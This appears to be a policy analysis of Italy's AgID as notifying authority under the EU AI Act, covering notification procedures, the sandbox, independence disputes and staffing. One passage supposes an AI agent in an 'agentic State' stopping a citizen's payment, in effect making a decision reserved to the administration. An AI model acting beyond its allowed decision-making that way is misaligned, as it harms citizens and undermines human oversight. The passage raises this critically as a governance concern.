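Evidence about AI in public offices is patchy. Between December 2025 and January 2026, FPA (2026), a company that organises events and research on public administration, surveyed 500 public employees and others who work in the sector. It asked about the effects of European recovery funding and the new AI strategies, and about what would follow. The respondents came from FPA's own community, whose members are probably more interested in innovation than the average official. The survey can therefore show what engaged people think, but it is a poor guide to how many offices use AI.

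The legal scholars Fantoni and Rallo (2026) found wide differences between "pioneer" administrations and those still exploring AI. They also describe unresolved tensions between legal compliance, environmental sustainability and digital sovereignty (control over the technology the state depends on). For example, the most capable model may come from a foreign company.

The business school SDA Bocconi (2026) based its conclusions on practical work with public bodies and small companies in AI-PACT, a European innovation hub that it coordinates, in a project that included five pilots. The school's report recommends thirteen actions, and those for public administrations concern governance, skills and measurement. The Task Force had identified skills and measurement as challenges in 2018. Both appear again eight years later, which suggests that AgID's early diagnosis was sound and that the white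 paper changed little in most offices.

### Opportunity, AI agents and the case for stronger safeguards

In July, De Biase (2026) praised AgID's guidelines in *Mario Nobile. La strategia Agid per la sovranità* as a strategy that stresses the opportunities of AI more than its dangers. In his view, AgID wants offices to understand the technology and choose for themselves rather than accept whatever vendors offer.

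AgID's presentations support this reading. Antonio Maria Tambato, who directs its work on innovation, highlighted the risks of ineffectiveness and of "not doing" when he discussed the national strategy in 2025 (Tambato (2025), in *Le Linee Guida sull'IA e la gestione dei dati*). His priorities for the guidelines included automating simple, repetitive research so that staff have time for more valuable work. The requirements are more cautious than this language, with safeguards that include classifying risks, training staff and keeping decisions with the administration. De Biase was writing before the final text appeared. AgID seems to encourage offices to use AI while asking them to take considerable care with it.

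On 26 November 2026, at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos, Nobile described an "agentic State" that acts before a citizen asks. In practice, he said, this means connecting public services with one another. Zazoom's *Verso uno Stato agentico servizi prima che il cittadino li chieda* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are already testing agents." AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, whereas chatbots mainly answer questions.

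In such a state, a family could receive a benefit without knowing it exists, and people who struggle with forms would probably gain the most. But the state would have to use data from one office to act in another, a practice the Task force questioned in 2018. A parent can refuse a nursery place that an agent offers, but an agent that stops a payment because two databases disagree has in effect made a decision that AgID's own guidelines leave to the administration. An official who approves hundreds of an agent's proposals a day may formally satisfy this rule without really deciding anything.

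Advocates of stronger safeguards doubt that an agency under the government should oversee AI. In October 2024 the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights organisation, proposed an independent AI authority, citing the use of AI in public decision-making and other fields (Hermes Center (2024)). It repeated the call in an addendum, Hermes Center (2025), the same month AgID published its first draft guidelines. The proposed authority would supervise AI systems on the market and monitor the bodies that certify them.

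The objection has some force, because AgID has to reach a target for new AI projects while writing rules that might slow them down. The Hermes Center's model would not entirely separate promotion from control either, since its authority would also cooperate with the government on industrial policy. But that authority would be more independent of the government of the day than AgID is. If an agent stopped a citizen's payment, this independence would matter most when the office responsible was a ministry that the government did not want to embarrass.

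## How AgID became Italy's notifying authority for AI and what the role involves

The AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants or picks out faces in a crowd. Before selling one, the provider has to show that the system meets rules on data quality, documentation, human oversight and security. In some cases an outside organisation, known as a conformity assessment body, has to check this. Its certificate is unreliable if it lacks expertise or depends on the companies it assesses, so each EU country needs an authority to assess these bodies, and in Italy AgID has this role.

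### What the AI Act requires of member states

Article 28 of the Act requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority, which assesses, designates, notifies and monitors conformity assessment bodies. The authority must be free of conflicts of interest with these bodies. The officials who decide on a designation cannot be the ones who assessed the applicant. The authority may not carry out conformity assessments or sell consulting services, and it needs enough staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law.

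Under article 70, each country also needs at least one market surveillance authority to check the AI systems themselves. Both types of authority must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate money, staff and equipment. But the Act does not require them to be separate from the government, except in a few sensitive fields such as policing. A government agency can therefore be a notifying authority if it can make its decisions impartially.

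### From the bill of 2024 to the decree of 2026

The Italian government named AgID and ACN as the country's AI authorities in the bill it presented to the Senate on 20 May 2024, before the AI Act had been signed. Parliament kept both in article 20 of Law 132, dated 23 September 2025, about seven weeks after the 2 August deadline for member states to name their authorities.

Article 20 makes AgID responsible for promoting innovation and the development of AI, and for the bodies that verify AI systems. ACN supervises the systems, carries out inspections and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU. The law left most of the detailed powers to a later decree.

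The cabinet gave that decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026. In *Il Sole 24 Ore*, P.Sol. (*Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act*) called Italy the first member state to adopt a comprehensive framework for the Act. A letter dated 3 July in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) asked the parliamentary committees to begin work without waiting for the opinions of the data protection authority, ACN and AgID. The committees therefore started without the opinion of AgID, which would have to carry out the notifying role.

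Legislative decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October. *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, Cristina Mingo's summary for Studio Cataldi, confirms that the final text makes AgID the notifying authority and puts ACN in charge of general market surveillance. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance supervise high-risk AI in their own sectors. The data protection authority oversees certain systems used in areas such as policing and justice.

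The final decree has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), compared with 51 in the version sent to the Senate. The June draft is still a useful guide to how the system should work, but its rules on costs, fines and the sandbox may differ in detail from those now in force.

### Notification step by step

A testing company in Turin that wanted to assess facial recognition software, for example, would apply to AgID because the company is established in Italy. Its application would describe the assessments it would carry out, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it is competent to judge. The company would attach an accreditation certificate from Accredia if it had one. Otherwise it would have to prove its competence with other documents.

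AgID then assesses Prova against the Act's requirements. Prova must be independent of the companies whose systems it checks, and it cannot advise them on how to build those systems. It needs liability insurance, secure procedures and enough expertise of its own to judge any work it gives to subcontractors. If its parent company also sold facial recognition cameras, AgID would have good reason to doubt Prova's independence.

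Under article 13 of the draft decree, published as *Schema di decreto legislativo*, AgID can use Accredia to assess and monitor applicants. This would help a small agency considerably, but AgID still makes the decision, and the official who makes it cannot be someone who assessed Prova.

If Prova meets the requirements, AgID designates it and notifies the European Commission and the other member states through an electronic system. They have two weeks to object if Prova has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, Prova becomes a notified body and can start work. If someone does, the Commission consults Italy and Prova and decides whether the designation is justified.

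After designation, AgID monitors Prova through regular audits and can order extra ones. Suppose an audit shows that Prova's only two biometrics specialists have left and that it has kept issuing certificates. AgID has to investigate without delay and hear Prova's side. Depending on how serious the problem is, AgID can limit the designation to the work Prova can still do, suspend it until Prova hires new specialists, or withdraw it.

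Prova would have ten days to tell the affected customers. AgID would have to examine the certificates Prova has issued and make it suspend or withdraw any that it should not have granted. If Prova's designation were withdrawn, the remaining certificates could stay valid for nine months, but only if the competent authority confirmed that the systems pose no risk and another notified body took responsibility for them. This protects customers who have done nothing wrong, but another body may not be willing to take over quickly.

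Under the draft, AgID can also fine a notified body that fails in its duties up to €3 million or 1.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving AgID false or incomplete information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For minor breaches, AgID can instead order the body to correct the problem or, if the breach has ended, publish a statement naming the body.

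The notified bodies pay for AgID's checks on whether they still meet the requirements. The draft refers to a general 2012 law that requires such fees to reflect the actual cost of the work. The draft does not expressly charge applicants for the first assessment, although the 2012 law might allow AgID to do so. Income from fines goes through the state budget and returns in full to AgID, which must use it mainly for its work under the decree. This gives AgID a small financial interest in imposing fines, but there will probably be very few bodies it can fine.

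It is unclear whether AgID has designated any body yet. A designation by the start of December 2026 would be surprising, because the decree had been in force for only six weeks and AgID must first define its procedures.

### How few AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems will never go near a company like Prova. Under article 43 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the type of check depends on what the system is for:

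| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it before sale | AgID's role |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition in a crowd | The provider, if it fully applies recognised EU standards; otherwise a notified body | Designates and monitors the Italian bodies |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place | None in the check itself |
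| Systems in seven other fields, including hiring, education and credit | The provider | None |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually a body working under the law on that product, where that law requires an outside check | Limited, because other authorities usually oversee these bodies |

An Italian company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses its own product. ACN may later discover that the assessment was poor, but AgID has no part in the process. Biometric software that only confirms that an employee is the person named on a badge does not count as high-risk under the biometrics heading.

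A provider that needs a notified body can choose one in another member state. For example, a company in Milan could go to an established German testing firm. So AgID may have only a few notified bodies to supervise in Italy, or for a time none.

The EU standards for biometric systems are late, which could increase demand for outside assessments. A provider can assess its own system only if the standards exist and it applies them in full. If they are still missing when the rules take effect, every such provider will need an outside assessment, and AgID's role will matter more than the Act's drafters probably intended.

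The delay in the standards is also one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744* (Unione europea, 2026), adopted on 8 July, explains that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards and the national systems for governance and conformity assessment were late. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in biometrics and hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027 (Tuffarelli and La Porta, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For AI built into products, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (BitMAT, *AI Act*).

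Italy benefited from the postponement. On the original timetable, the first group of rules would have applied almost three months before the decree gave AgID its powers. AgID now has a little over thirteen months between the decree's entry into force and the date those rules apply. In practice it has less, because a company like Prova must complete the notification procedure and then have time to assess its first customers' systems before that date.

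### The sandbox and the coordination committee

AgID has a wider role in the regulatory sandbox, which it manages with ACN. Developers can use the sandbox to test AI systems under supervision before placing them on the market, including systems that would never need a notified body. A start-up that makes software for ranking job applicants could ask the authorities how the rules apply to it, agree a test plan with them and correct problems before its first sale. If it follows the plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith, it does not risk a fine under the AI Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes.

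Under the draft, an operational group with equal numbers from the two agencies does the daily work. The group examines applications, selects projects, approves test plans and checks that developers keep to them, partly through system logs and audits. Small companies and start-ups have priority. Universities and the National Research Council can help with technical questions. The group's members receive no extra pay or expenses, although following a single complex project could take specialists many weeks.

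The AI Act originally required every country to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but Italy had not adopted the decree by then. It is unclear whether the Italian sandbox has opened since. Under the draft, the directors of AgID and ACN must first issue joint decrees on who can enter and how the group works, so an opening in the first few weeks is unlikely.

A coordination committee at the Presidency of the Council sets the sandbox's general direction. Under Law 132, its members are the directors general of the two agencies and the head of the Department for Digital Transformation. The financial regulators attend when the committee discusses matters within their remit. According to the draft, the committee sets the priorities for testing and the order in which developers are selected. It can also give common directions for the agencies' guidelines and their agreements with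 other authorities.

These powers do not extend to individual notifications, so the committee cannot instruct AgID to designate Prova. The sandbox is less protected from the committee, whose priorities could decide which of two competing start-ups enters first. One of the committee's three members runs a government department. Such influence may be acceptable in innovation policy, where governments have to choose what to support, but developers should be able to see the reasons for the choice.

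### The dispute over independence

The data protection authority objected to the government's plan before the bill reached parliament. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, wrote to parliament and the government that his authority already had the competence and independence to apply the AI Act. He argued that because AI systems often process personal data, the same authority should apply both the AI Act and data protection law. Otherwise a person harmed by an AI system might have to deal with two authorities that interpret the same facts differently.

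In November 2024, the European Commission commented on the bill and reminded Italy that the authorities supervising high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes need the same level of independence as data protection authorities. This comment applied more to market surveillance, which the bill gave to ACN, than to AgID's work with conformity assessment bodies. The 2026 decree largely addresses the Commission's point by having the data protection authority supervise these systems.

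The government chose the two agencies mainly for practical reasons. In the *Relazione tecnica*, the technical report on the draft decree from June 2026, it argues that both already have relevant experience and suitable structures. A new authority would have needed premises, staff and a budget, but parliament had required the government to carry out the reform without extra spending.

This is a good argument against creating a new body, but a weak one against choosing the data protection authority, which also existed already. A better argument against Stanzione's proposal is that his authority protects a fundamental right, and promoting the development of AI would have fitted badly with that. The authority also had no special experience in supervising testing laboratories. However, the government could have given it market surveillance and left promotion and notification to AgID. The government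 did not do so, which suggests that it also wanted to keep AI policy, including its security side, close to the Presidency of the Council.

AgID's dependence on the government poses a real but limited risk to notification, because these decisions get more outside scrutiny than most of the agency's others. Article 13 of the draft does not exempt decisions on notified bodies from the government's directives to AgID, and a minister might want it to approve an Italian applicant quickly so that local companies do not have to go abroad. But the Commission and 26 other countries can object, and the Commission can later investigate a notified body whose competence it doubts. If AgID wrongly refused or withdrew Prova's designation, Prova could go to the administrative courts.

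### Promoting AI and overseeing its assessors

AgID's two AI tasks can conflict. *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025) requires public authorities to promote the development and use of AI, and article 20 assigns this task specifically to AgID. As notifying authority, the agency may also have to suspend a body whose certificates Italian companies need to sell their products.

This does not in itself breach article 28, which prohibits conflicts of interest with conformity assessment bodies, not a general interest in the success of AI. An agency can want more Italian AI products and still insist on competent assessors, since a reliable certificate helps good companies sell. The ban on consultancy covers only services offered on a commercial or competitive basis, so AgID can publish free guidance for public offices and developers.

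Article 29 of the draft allows AgID and ACN to involve notified bodies in the sandbox through formal agreements, and AgID supervises this cooperation. AgID could therefore audit Prova a few months after working with it on a test project. If the project depended on Prova's laboratory, AgID's sandbox staff would have a reason to want Prova to pass.

AgID could reduce this risk by keeping the officials who audit notified bodies out of the sandbox and by publishing its agreements with those bodies. Article 28 already requires that different people assess an applicant and decide on it. A large agency could easily separate auditors from sandbox staff as well, but this may be difficult for AgID because it would need several people with the same rare expertise. They would also all still work under the same director general.

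### Staff and money

In the technical report, the government provides no new funds for AgID, though it acknowledges the agency's "persistent" shortage of staff and money. It notes that AgID has repeatedly pointed out the need for more of both as its responsibilities have grown. But it concludes that AgID can absorb the new tasks gradually, because they resemble its existing ones and the agency already has the necessary skills "at least in part".

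AgID will handle applications, audits and withdrawals much as it does for providers of electronic signatures, but it needs quite different technical knowledge. It now has to decide whether a laboratory can properly test a facial recognition system, for example whether the laboratory would notice that the system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, whereas for electronic signatures it relies on auditors whom others have approved. Someone at AgID has to understand that question even if Accredia does most of the assessment.

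ACN starts from a stronger position. According to the same technical report, its funding has grown steadily since 2021, and its authorised staff can reach 669 in 2026. AgID's cap of 150 dates from 2012, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and ACN also has to protect the country from cyberattacks. But if AgID is still close to that size, ACN's authorised staff is more than four times as large. ACN can also move specialists from related work more easily.

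The lack of new money is less serious because few bodies are likely to apply. A few experienced officials, with Accredia's help, could probably supervise two or three notified bodies. The sandbox may need more staff time, and no fee clearly covers it. AgID needs specialists before it can assess its first applicant, but the audit fees begin only once it has a notified body to audit.
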